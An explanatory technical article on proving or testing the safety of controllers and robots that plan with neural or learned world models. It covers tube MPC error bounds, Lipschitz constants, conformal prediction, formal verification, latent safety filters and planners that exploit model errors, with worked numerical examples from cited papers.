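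TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. Until engineers can show that a neural network meets a given integrity level, the straightforward choice is to keep the trip conventional and claim no risk reduction from the network.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend keeping a human in the loop and providing failsafes, so that a plant can keep operating safely if the AI fails. They also say large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems.

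## Which steps of the safety proof fail when the model is neural?

The proof for tube MPC doesn't depend on where the model came from. It needs a bound on the one-step error, feedback that shrinks the gap between plant and plan, a safe region where every plan can end, and limits on quantities the controller can measure. A neural network can replace an equation or be added to one if these conditions hold.

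Suppose the reactor's engineers keep x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5u and add a small network N(u), which corrects the heater's effect by up to 0.5 degrees. Without the network, the error bound was 1 degree, half of it for outside disturbances and half for the heater. With the network, the heater's share falls to 0.1, so the bound is 0.6. The network's output changes by at most 0.1 degrees per unit of heating. With the usual correction of −0.8, the gap e between plant and plan then satisfies

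|e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + 0.08|e| + 0.6

A gap of at most 1.43 degrees therefore stays at most 1.43, and the plan may go up to 8.57 degrees instead of 8. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Proving that the values 0.6 and 0.1 are correct is the hard part. Engineers who can't prove it can still check the limits with the old equation and its bound of 1, and use the network only to predict profit. A bad network then lowers their profit, but the temperature stays within its limit as long as the old bound holds.

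### Errors at states nobody has tested

A low test error means that the network predicted well on data its developers had set aside. It says nothing certain about other states. To cover the gaps between tested points, engineers need a limit on how sharply the plant and the network can change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the nearest tested point is a distance r away, then

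error ≤ error at the tested point + (L_plant + L_network) · r

Suppose that, after averaging out the disturbances, the heater correction is wrong by at most 0.08 degrees at every tested heating level. If every level is within 0.1 units of a tested one, and the constants for the network and the plant are both 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 degrees everywhere. The network's constant can be bounded from its weights, but the plant's is an assumption about physics that is false if part of the heater cuts out at a certain power.

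This test needs about 50 heating levels. With the same spacing, four such quantities need about 6 million combinations, and ten need about 10¹⁷.

The controller also influences which states the plant visits. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all earn the same reward, and its predictions of that reward have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner will overestimate the reward of its top-ranked plan by 3.2 on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that it can get worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

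*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot's learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. According to Delgrange, current estimates of a learned model's error often assume fixed data or fully explored states, and this assumption fails once the robot changes its behaviour.

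### Gaussian processes and conformal prediction

A Gaussian process predicts a function's values from nearby data, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. If the measurements are exact, multiplying this uncertainty by the function's norm gives a guaranteed bound on the prediction error. The norm measures how rough the function is according to the kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are.

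Suppose engineers know a model's error exactly at two temperatures 2 degrees apart, and use a common kernel with a length scale of 2 degrees. The bound on the error halfway between them is 0.17 times the norm, which is 0.35 degrees if the norm is 2 and 1.7 degrees if it is 10. Data can give a lower limit on the norm but not an upper one, because a narrow spike in the error between the measurements would raise the norm without changing either measurement.

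*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) points out that one recent kernel method depends on a known norm bound. The paper's own method needs Lipschitz constants instead. A standard Gaussian process also slows as data accumulate, while a network's computing time depends only on its size.

Conformal prediction can bound a network's error without using a norm. Engineers might set aside 99 measured errors that played no part in training, sort them, and use the 95th smallest as the bound. The next error then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the network is. This holds if the 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. For a probability of 99.999%, engineers need at least 99,999 calibration errors. With fewer, the method gives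 an infinite bound.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all situations. If the reactor spends 4% of its time near its limit, the bound could fail every time it is there and the guarantee would still hold. Exchangeability also fails when the controller takes the plant to states that are rare in the calibration data.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) addresses this distribution shift by giving more weight to calibration points near the planned state. The guaranteed probability then falls depending on how much the errors at the planned state differ from those at the calibration points. Measuring this difference requires data from the planned state, so without that data the theory assumes that the error distribution changes gradually.

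In their simulations, the controller plans 15 steps ahead and allows a 0.67% chance of a wrong bound at each step, or 10% per plan. Each replanning adds another 0.67% to the total the theorem allows for. After 150 replannings, the theorem guarantees nothing, even without distribution shift. A controller that replans every minute would get there in two and a half hours. (The real failure rate may be much lower, because the theorem simply adds the probabilities.)

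The hardest test used a learned model of a quadcopter with 12 states. The quadcopter had to fly around a sphere surrounded by a thin shell where the model had no training data and an extra force pushed the aircraft down. The conformal controller succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and ordinary MPC in 4 of 10. One of the conformal controller's two failures was a numerical problem without a collision. If both controllers were equally good, a lead this large would still occur in about one in twelve comparisons. The software leaves out an error term that the theory includes, and it adds correlated measurements during the flight, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs.

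### How errors grow along a plan

A planner that looks ten steps ahead usually feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. If every one-step error is at most ε and the model has Lipschitz constant L, the error after h steps is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind for learned models, and *ATLAS* (2026) proves it for predictions of latent states. With a one-step error of 0.1, the bounds are:

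| Lipschitz constant L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 665 |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore be enough for one plant and useless for another. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) says constants above 1 are typical in chaotic systems and in manipulation with a lot of contact, such as a robot hand turning an object. It proposes predicting the distant state directly instead of step by step. This avoids amplifying the error at every step, but the network then has to learn a function that may get harder to learn as the horizon grows.

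Even a constant slightly above 1 requires a large reserve for errors. Alsmeier and colleagues simulate a drone that moves only up and down, with a constant of 1.05 and plans of 30 steps. By the last tightened step, the reserve takes up 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. Feedback can slow this growth, as it did for the reactor, but only if engineers can prove that the feedback shrinks the gap in every state the plant may reach.

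The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks.

The easy alternative is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. This gives a valid upper bound, but *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) calls it loose and overly pessimistic. Suppose the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With a one-step error of 0.1, the product gives an error bound of about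 35,000 after ten steps, while the true constant gives a bound of 1.

A single constant also applies the network's steepest slope to every state. Calculating a separate bound around each planned path avoids this but takes more computation.

### Networks with built-in stability

Developers can limit the constant during training by shrinking the weights whenever the product of the layers' constants exceeds a chosen value. This slows the growth of errors over successive steps, but it makes the one-step error larger if the plant stretches distances more than the limit allows the model to. For example, suppose the plant moves two states from 10 degrees apart to 15, a factor of 1.5, while the model can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.9. The model can then predict a separation of at most 9 degrees. The errors in its two predictions must total at least the missing 6 degrees, so at least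 one of them is 3 degrees or more.

Other designs guarantee the stability of the whole loop. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) combines a copy of the plant's model with a network that is stable whatever values its weights take, such as a recurrent equilibrium network. Developers can then train the network for any goal and stop at any time, and the loop will be stable.

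The stability guarantee requires the plant to be stable already or to have a simpler controller that stabilises it. If the model is wrong, the guarantee also requires a condition on the mismatch between model and plant. It doesn't ensure that the plant stays within its limits. In the simulations, robots that already settle at a target learn to avoid collisions through the training objective, so the stability theorem doesn't rule out a collision.

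### A safe place to end the plan

A terminal set is easy to find for the reactor, because it cools by itself when the extra heating stops. The network N doesn't change this. With no extra heating, the highest planned temperature of 8.57 falls to at most 0.9 × 8.57 + 0.5 ≈ 8.2 in the next minute.

A plant that doesn't settle by itself needs an active backup rule. For a fully neural model, the first difficulty may arise at the target. A trained network usually predicts a slight drift at rest, whereas an equation written in deviations from normal predicts no change. Moldenhauer and colleagues note that if the model isn't exact at the target, their approach can show only that the plant gets close to it.

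Alsmeier and colleagues use two regions, one inside the other. Plans must end in the inner region, and the backup rule must bring the model from anywhere in the outer region into the inner one within a step. The gap between the regions leaves room for the errors that build up during the plan. The permitted one-step error is proportional to the size of this gap divided by Lᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of steps in the plan. For the drone, the divisor is 4.1. With L = 1.5 and N = 10, it is 38, so a loose estimate of L can make the permitted error too small for any training to achieve.

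Data are also scarce where the backup matters most, since operators try to keep the plant away from emergencies. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid the terminal condition by penalising plans that don't reach the target region. Their theorem covers the plans the optimiser finds, but doesn't guarantee that the optimiser will find another plan at the next step. A backup that works without the network, such as full cooling or a robot's brakes, is easier to trust if engineers have tested it on the real plant.

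### Limits on a latent state

The latent state of a learned world model may consist of hundreds of numbers without units. The bound in *ATLAS* applies to such states, but a latent error of 0.65 does not mean an error of 0.65 degrees. Dividing every latent number by 1,000 and adjusting the surrounding layers to match would make the latent errors 1,000 times smaller without improving any prediction.

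To convert latent errors into degrees, developers need a decoder, a network that estimates the temperature from the latent state. If the decoder's output can change by up to 20 degrees per latent unit, a latent error of 0.65 could mean an error of 13 degrees. The decoder adds its own error, which developers must also bound, including at untested states.

No decoder can recover information that the latent state has lost. If the latent state omits the hidden obstacle in Wang and colleagues' example, the error bound must be large enough to cover the difference between a clear path and a collision, which leaves the planner with hardly any room to act. A network that predicts measured quantities, such as temperatures or joint angles, avoids the problem of units, but it can still omit a variable that no sensor measures.

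### What verification proves

Formal verification calculates a set that contains every output a network can produce for a given range of inputs. One widely used method, CROWN, encloses each nonlinear function in the network between straight lines and combines these lines into upper and lower bounds on the output.

Keeping track of how quantities depend on each other makes these sets much smaller. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is zero, but a method that treats the two terms as unrelated gives a range from −2 to 2. This excess accumulates at every step. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) simulated a drone with a neural controller for up to five times longer than in their standard test. The calculated sets became infinitely large for 42% of the trajectories. Splitting the starting range into smaller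 pieces reduced this to 24%.

Penalising large sets during training can also make networks easier to verify. The sets become much tighter, and performance is only slightly worse.

The largest systems in this work from 2026 have known equations of motion:

| System | States | Source of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 coupled drones | 168 | Known equations | All 100 simulated runs stayed inside the tubes |
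| 6 coupled drones | 72 | Known equations | Position ranges 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling |
| Robot pushing a T-shaped block | 5 | Neural network | All simulated runs stayed inside the tubes |

The 72-state system is from Shen and Chou. The other two are from Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*. To plan quickly, their controller replaces the model with a linear approximation around the planned path and bounds the resulting error. For the neural model, including this error made the tubes 99% larger on average, but without it some runs left the tubes. One iteration of the calculation took 0.76 seconds, within the one-second control step.

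For learned models, both methods prove only properties of the network's predictions, not of the plant's behavior. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and Fang and colleagues state that they don't formally consider learning error. If a network had learned the wrong sign for the reactor's gain, verification would correctly prove that heating lowers the predicted temperature. To prove anything about the plant, engineers also need a bound on the network's error. Both papers suggest using conformal prediction to get this bound, which would make the guarantee probabilistic.

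### A neural controller for a simulated reactor

Alsmeier and colleagues work through most of these steps for a simulated chemical reactor with four measured concentrations and one input, the concentration of the feed. The plant's equations are known. The network replaces the optimiser and is trained on inputs computed by a robust MPC. Any difference between the plant input from the network and the one from the MPC acts as a disturbance, which the MPC can be designed to allow for.

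*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* uses the same idea for a two-wheeled pendulum, but this 2025 paper assumes the size of the difference. Alsmeier and colleagues derive it:

1. They allow the network's input to differ from the MPC's by 0.05, a tenth of the input range. Together with outside disturbances, this can shift the concentrations by up to 0.0035 per step.
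2. The plant's Lipschitz constant is about 1.11, so over nine steps the shift can grow to 0.05. The MPC tightens each limit by that amount, which uses up a quarter of the permitted range.
3. They estimate the MPC's own Lipschitz constant as 3.15 and keep the network's below 3.5. If the network is wrong by at most 0.01 at the training points, every state must then lie within 0.006 of a training point.
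4. Covering the region takes 6.4 million points. The MPC needs about 21 milliseconds for each, so calculating them one after another would take about 37 hours.

The trained network's error was at most 0.0014 at these points. In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, its largest error was 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05, and every concentration and input stayed within its limits. The network took 0.6 milliseconds per decision, about 35 times faster than the MPC.

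The proof depends on constants that Alsmeier and colleagues estimated numerically. They measured the MPC's slope at 10,000 points and could have missed steeper places between them. If the slope were 10 somewhere, the guaranteed error bound there would be 0.09 instead of 0.05. An MPC's input can also change abruptly where a different limit becomes active, so each state needs a nearby training point on the same side of such a change, which the spacing of the points alone doesn't ensure. The observed errors are far below the permitted ones, which suggests that the network has some margin but doesn't replace the missing bound.

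### Counting trials instead

Engineers who can't establish the premises of a proof could try to show by testing alone that failures are rare. If a system fails in one of 100,000 trials on average, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 300,000. Engineers therefore need about that many trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in total.

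If each trial is a day of operation, 100 robots would need more than eight years to complete the trials. The trials must also be independent and representative of later use. Changing the network, even to improve it, produces a different system, so the earlier trials are no longer direct evidence of its safety. Simulated trials are much easier to run, but they measure only how often the system fails in the simulator.

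By the same calculation, the 100 successful runs of Alsmeier and colleagues show only that the failure rate is probably below 3% per run. The 16,000 decisions don't count as 16,000 trials, because each one depends on those before it in the same run.

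## Do these practices protect robots that plan with learned world models?

Robot researchers have adapted several of these practices to learned world models, mainly safety filters and corrections based on measured errors. In their experiments the filters prevent many spills, collisions and toppled objects, but none has been proven to keep the robot safe. The main difficulty is finding out, while the robot is moving, how wrong its model is.

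### A safety filter that works from camera images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody can write this limit as x ≤ 10. The cameras don't show where the sweets are inside the bag, and equations for a soft bag full of sweets would be extremely hard to write. They therefore built a latent safety filter, in four steps:

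1. They trained a world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories with images from two cameras. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them. In the rest it picked up the bag, with a spill in 150 cases and without one in 150.
2. They labelled the images that showed a failure and trained a classifier on the latent states. Its output, ℓ(z), is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
3. They used reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn a safety value V(z) and a backup policy that tries to keep this value high.
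4. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow each proposed action. If V is above 0.3 there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

Apart from a discount factor that helps the training converge, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all actions. V is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The robot driving towards a wall in the earlier example needs 4 metres to stop. At 3 metres from the wall its present margin is 3, but its value is −1, because even full braking comes a metre too late. Control theorists call this calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The predictive safety filter described earlier searches for a backup plan at every step, while this one learns the answer in advance.

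In a simulated test, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had visibly fallen at step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a bag they had secretly sealed, so it learned to lift the bag by the closed end. Without the filter, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 runs, and in 3 of those it spilled only one. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

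The same filter worked with green and purple Skittles bags and a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of these bags, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the learned dynamics didn't carry over to them. This is plant-model mismatch, and the filter's only margin for it is the fixed threshold of 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value leave the filter without formal assurances. The filter also can't protect against outcomes that the world model can't predict, so the training data must include some failures.

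### Treating uncertain predictions as dangerous

A world model can make a dangerous action look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car in the prediction vanished from the area and reappeared in a safe place. Researchers call such a plausible but false prediction a hallucination. A safety filter that relies on it will let the car enter the forbidden area.

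Their method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the same next latent state. The networks tend to disagree where the training data are sparse. UNISafe measures this disagreement, u, after subtracting the noise that the networks predict, and treats any prediction with u above a threshold as a failure. The safety value then steers the robot away from uncertain situations as well as known failures.

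The developers choose the threshold by applying conformal prediction to recorded trajectories they set aside. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, since a new trajectory like the recorded ones will rarely exceed the threshold. It doesn't limit missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations. The threshold still affects how many dangers the filter misses. In a simulated test with unseen failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised its threshold by 0.3.

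They also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter, and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and the share of runs in which the robot neither failed nor finished rose from 1% to 8%.

This approach assumes that the networks disagree whenever the prediction is wrong. But networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, as the ten networks in the cooling trials did. If five models of the reactor learned from the same records, all five would predict a gain near 5. If a technician then installed a stronger heater, all five would still predict a gain near 5, which would now be too low.

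Uncertainty estimates can also become misleading during long predictions, as Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* for the type of world model used by Dreamer, a widely used family of reinforcement-learning agents. They started predictions from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks, ran the model for 50 steps without new images, and replayed the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar states, the ensemble's uncertainty started high but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The model's predictions had apparently drifted back to familiar situations, where the networks agree, although the real robot would have been somewhere else.

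By contrast, when an ensemble predicted physical states such as joint angles, its predictions became unstable but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gives a warning. The latent models also overestimated the rewards in these long predictions, perhaps because the familiar situations were mostly ones in which the agent did well. With a new image at every step, their predictions stayed accurate or soon improved. The latent ensemble is thus a better guide to the next step than to the whole imagined future on which a safety value depends. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how these models represent the world, so a better measure of uncertainty may not be enough.

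### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold for switching to the backup policy and leave the safety value unchanged. Their method, ACoFi, compares the value the filter predicts for an action with the value it recalculates from the new image one step later. If the filter predicts 5 and then recalculates 3, the shortfall is 2. A recalculated value higher than the prediction counts as a shortfall of zero. ACoFi records these shortfalls and raises the threshold when they become larger or more frequent.

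To decide how much to add, ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference. Ordinary conformal prediction needs exchangeable errors, which successive errors of a moving robot are not. The adaptive version instead corrects itself by feedback. The user chooses a target miss rate α, such as 0.2. At each step the method calculates a bound that a share 1 − αₜ of the past errors stayed below, and checks whether the new error exceeds it. It then updates

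αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, every miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the next bound stricter, and every success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. After five misses in a row from a start of 0.2, αₜ reaches zero and the bound becomes infinite, so another miss is impossible.

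This is why the method needs no assumption about the errors. The changes in αₜ add up to λ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, and αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Over T steps, the miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

if αₜ starts at α. With the settings above, that is 17/T.

The guarantee covers how often misses occur, not their size or timing. A useless method that repeatedly set an infinite bound for four steps and a bound of zero for the fifth would also miss about 20% of the time.

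In a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, ACoFi with α = 0.1 reduced unsafe steps to 20 per 1,000, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, but only 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative, so the count comes from the same network whose errors the method is supposed to handle. They describe the guarantee as soft, and it doesn't establish that the backup policy is safe.

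### Comparing predictions with what the robot sees

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that both signals can stay small when the world model is wrong. Their filter measures the prediction error directly. At every step it compares the latent state that the model predicted, ẑ, with the latent state z that the encoder infers from the new camera images:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius q. The filter then finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the next prediction. If this value is above the threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action.

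A maximum radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense. Cao and Bansal set it with calibration trajectories. The filter starts with this radius, so it is most cautious at the beginning, before it has measured any errors.

They first tested the idea on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. The world model had learned from 1,500 trajectories at normal speed. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted.

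| Filter | What it watches | What happened in the slippery zone |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Disagreement among networks | The networks kept agreeing, and the car collided |
| ACoFi | Drops in the safety value from one step to the next | The score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car collided |
| Cao and Bansal | Gap between predicted and observed latent states | The gap rose sharply, and the backup policy steered the car away |

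ACoFi failed because its safety value came from the same wrong world model. According to this value, the car was becoming safer, so there was no shortfall to correct. The example shows how the two older methods can fail, but a single case chosen for that purpose doesn't show how often they do.

In a broader test, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Its world model was trained on 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. With the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by feeding it images up to four steps old. With these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled because the ensemble classified so many situations as unfamiliar. The new filter had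 the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain latent filter. It also left more runs unfinished than it had with the unaltered model, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, which makes 480 runs:

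- In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would have failed.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi rescued hardly any. UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many.
- When the images were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second, the new filter again rescued many throws, while the best of the others rescued half as many.

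These results are encouraging for a method that adds only about 20 milliseconds to each step. But a replayed recording doesn't react to the filter as a working controller would, and each condition had only 20 trials. Even 20 rescues out of 20 would show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

### How often the error may exceed the radius

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about the radius. It combines two bounds. Adaptive conformal inference limits how often the error exceeds the adaptive radius q. The calibration limits how often it exceeds the maximum radius: with probability at least 1 − α_cal, this happens in at most a share α_traj of the steps of a new trajectory. The filter uses the smaller of the two radii, so each miss must exceed at least one of them, and the two shares add up. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the total share of misses is therefore at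 most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

For the simulated arm, α is 0.2, α_traj is 0.1, λ is 0.05 and α_cal is 0.05. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at the normal rate, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47. The theorem therefore guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the error exceeds its radius in no more than 47 of the 100 steps.

The figure is higher than necessary because the last term covers deviations in both directions. Too many misses can occur only if αₜ falls, and it can fall by at most 0.24 from 0.2. This limits the excess over 20% to 4.8 percentage points in 100 steps and the total to about 35%. Over a very long run, both the original figure and this lower one approach 30%. With the settings for the real arm, the long-run figure is 45%, which holds with a probability of at least 75%.

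A vase can topple within a few steps, and the theorem allows the misses to fall in exactly those steps. The theorem also assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. This assumption can fail if the floor becomes slippery or the filter's interventions lead to new situations, and errors may then exceed the maximum radius much more often. Cao and Bansal therefore say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee.

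### Compared with the bias update and the tube

The new filter resembles the bias update in industrial MPC, since both use the latest gaps between prediction and measurement. But the filter uses only the size of the gap, not its sign, so it allows for an error in any direction. This makes it more cautious than necessary when the error is steady, and it never makes the predictions more accurate. However, adding a fixed correction to a latent state, as the bias update would, could easily be wrong, because the same numbers may mean something different in another situation.

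The set of possible states around the prediction also resembles the tube in tube MPC, but the filter's radius covers only the next prediction. The safety value at each point inside it is still based on the assumption that the world model is right from then on. In tube MPC, engineers assume an error bound in advance, and the tube allows for an error of that size at every future step.

Suppose the robot driving towards a wall has brakes only half as strong as its model assumes. At 4 metres per second it needs 8 metres to stop, not 4. But after a tenth of a second of braking, the model's predicted speed is wrong by only 0.1 metres per second. A filter given the size of this error in advance, but which allowed for it only once, would calculate a stopping distance of 4.2 metres and start braking almost 4 metres too late. In practice the filter couldn't be given the error in advance, because a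 robot that hasn't braked has no data about its brakes. The same lack of excitation misleads adaptive controllers.

The comparison also depends on the encoder. If the encoder fails to detect an obstacle, the predicted and inferred states can match exactly and both be wrong, as with the reactor's faulty thermometer.

### Predicting hallucinations and collecting the missing data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that world models mainly hallucinate because their training data leave gaps. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from simulated robots and games, and found three kinds of hallucination:

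- The encoder and decoder can reconstruct the scene wrongly before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze, for example, came back with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The model can ignore the action. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error grows.
- A long prediction can drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a goal in Pong.

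A model that ignores actions has the same fault as the early cooling networks at Google, whose gains were zero. Comparing predicted and observed latent states could miss an error like the one in the maze example.

Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signals that need no extra training. The first turns the predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last stages of its calculation. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal's rank correlation with prediction quality had a magnitude of about 0.8.

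That result doesn't contradict Berger and colleagues, who studied a different type of model over longer predictions, with actions chosen by a policy. A correlation of 0.8 is useful for deciding where to collect data, but it doesn't bound the error in any particular case, so it can't replace the error bound in a tube.

The signals can also guide data collection. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly carried out the action sequence with the highest predicted hallucination. Hansen and Wang then retrained the model with 50 trajectories per task and scored a planner from 0 to 1 on ten unfamiliar tasks.

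| Additional training data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| The agent does nothing | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen for high predicted hallucination | 0.33 |
| Expert policy or human play | 0.36 |
| All of these | 0.39 |

The scores come from only three episodes per task, but they are consistent with what control engineers know about excitation. Data from an agent that did nothing seem to have made planning worse. All these tasks were simulated. A real robot that seeks out the situations it predicts least accurately could damage itself or its surroundings, so it would need the same margin below its limits as a plant does during a test.

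### Planners that exploit model errors

Planners tend to choose plans whose reward the model overestimates, and the problem can grow as they search harder. In the earlier example, all plans earn the same reward, so comparing more of them gains nothing, but it raises the average overestimate from 1.5 with 10 plans to more than twice that with 1,000.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) observed this in published latent world models. One of the planners it tested was the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. As the search went on, the predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost stopped falling or rose. The paper treats the resulting plans as adversarial examples, inputs that make a network fail, which the search finds as a side effect of minimising predicted cost.

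Planners that follow the model's gradients have the same weakness, because nothing keeps their actions close to the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes correcting the trajectories the planner produces and retraining the model on them. This resembles re-identifying a plant after the controller has changed, and it has to be repeated for the same reason, since a planner with a new model will visit new states.

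Other remedies work during operation. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the world model after every action, using the transition just observed, and then plans again. This is adaptive MPC with a neural model, and the past failures of adaptive control are a reason to check how the model changes during long periods without informative data. *MEND* (2026) searches the predicted scene for suspicious patches and moves them towards values typical of valid states. That should make the prediction more plausible, but it may still be wrong. The latent models of Berger and colleagues also drifted towards familiar states, and their predictions were wrong. MEND can instead save the suspicious predictions for later retraining, which avoids this risk.

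An agent can also fall back on a simpler policy when the planned action looks worse in reward or safety. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes an agent, SPOWL, that learns a cautious policy alongside its world model. At each step, SPOWL compares the planner's action with the policy's and uses the planner's only if its expected reward is at least as high and its expected safety cost is no higher. SPOWL plans just three steps ahead, so prediction errors have little time to grow, and it uses learned estimates for everything after that.

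They tested SPOWL in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots collect rewards and incur a cost when they do something unsafe. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode after 5 million training steps:

| Task | Planner that ignores safety | SafeDreamer, an earlier safe agent | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | Reward 27.5, cost 52.3 | Reward 12.0, cost 10.3 | Reward 26.9, cost 1.5 |
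| Simple robot, harder course | Reward 27.4, cost 179 | Reward 5.2, cost 0 | Reward 13.7, cost 4.8 |
| Four-legged robot | Reward 61.0, cost 70.9 | Reward 0.2, cost 0 | Reward 38.9, cost 2.0 |

On the easier course, SPOWL avoided almost all the cost and lost hardly any reward. On the other two, it lost between a third and half of the reward. SafeDreamer's cost of zero on the last task is little evidence of safety, because its software couldn't start collecting data there.

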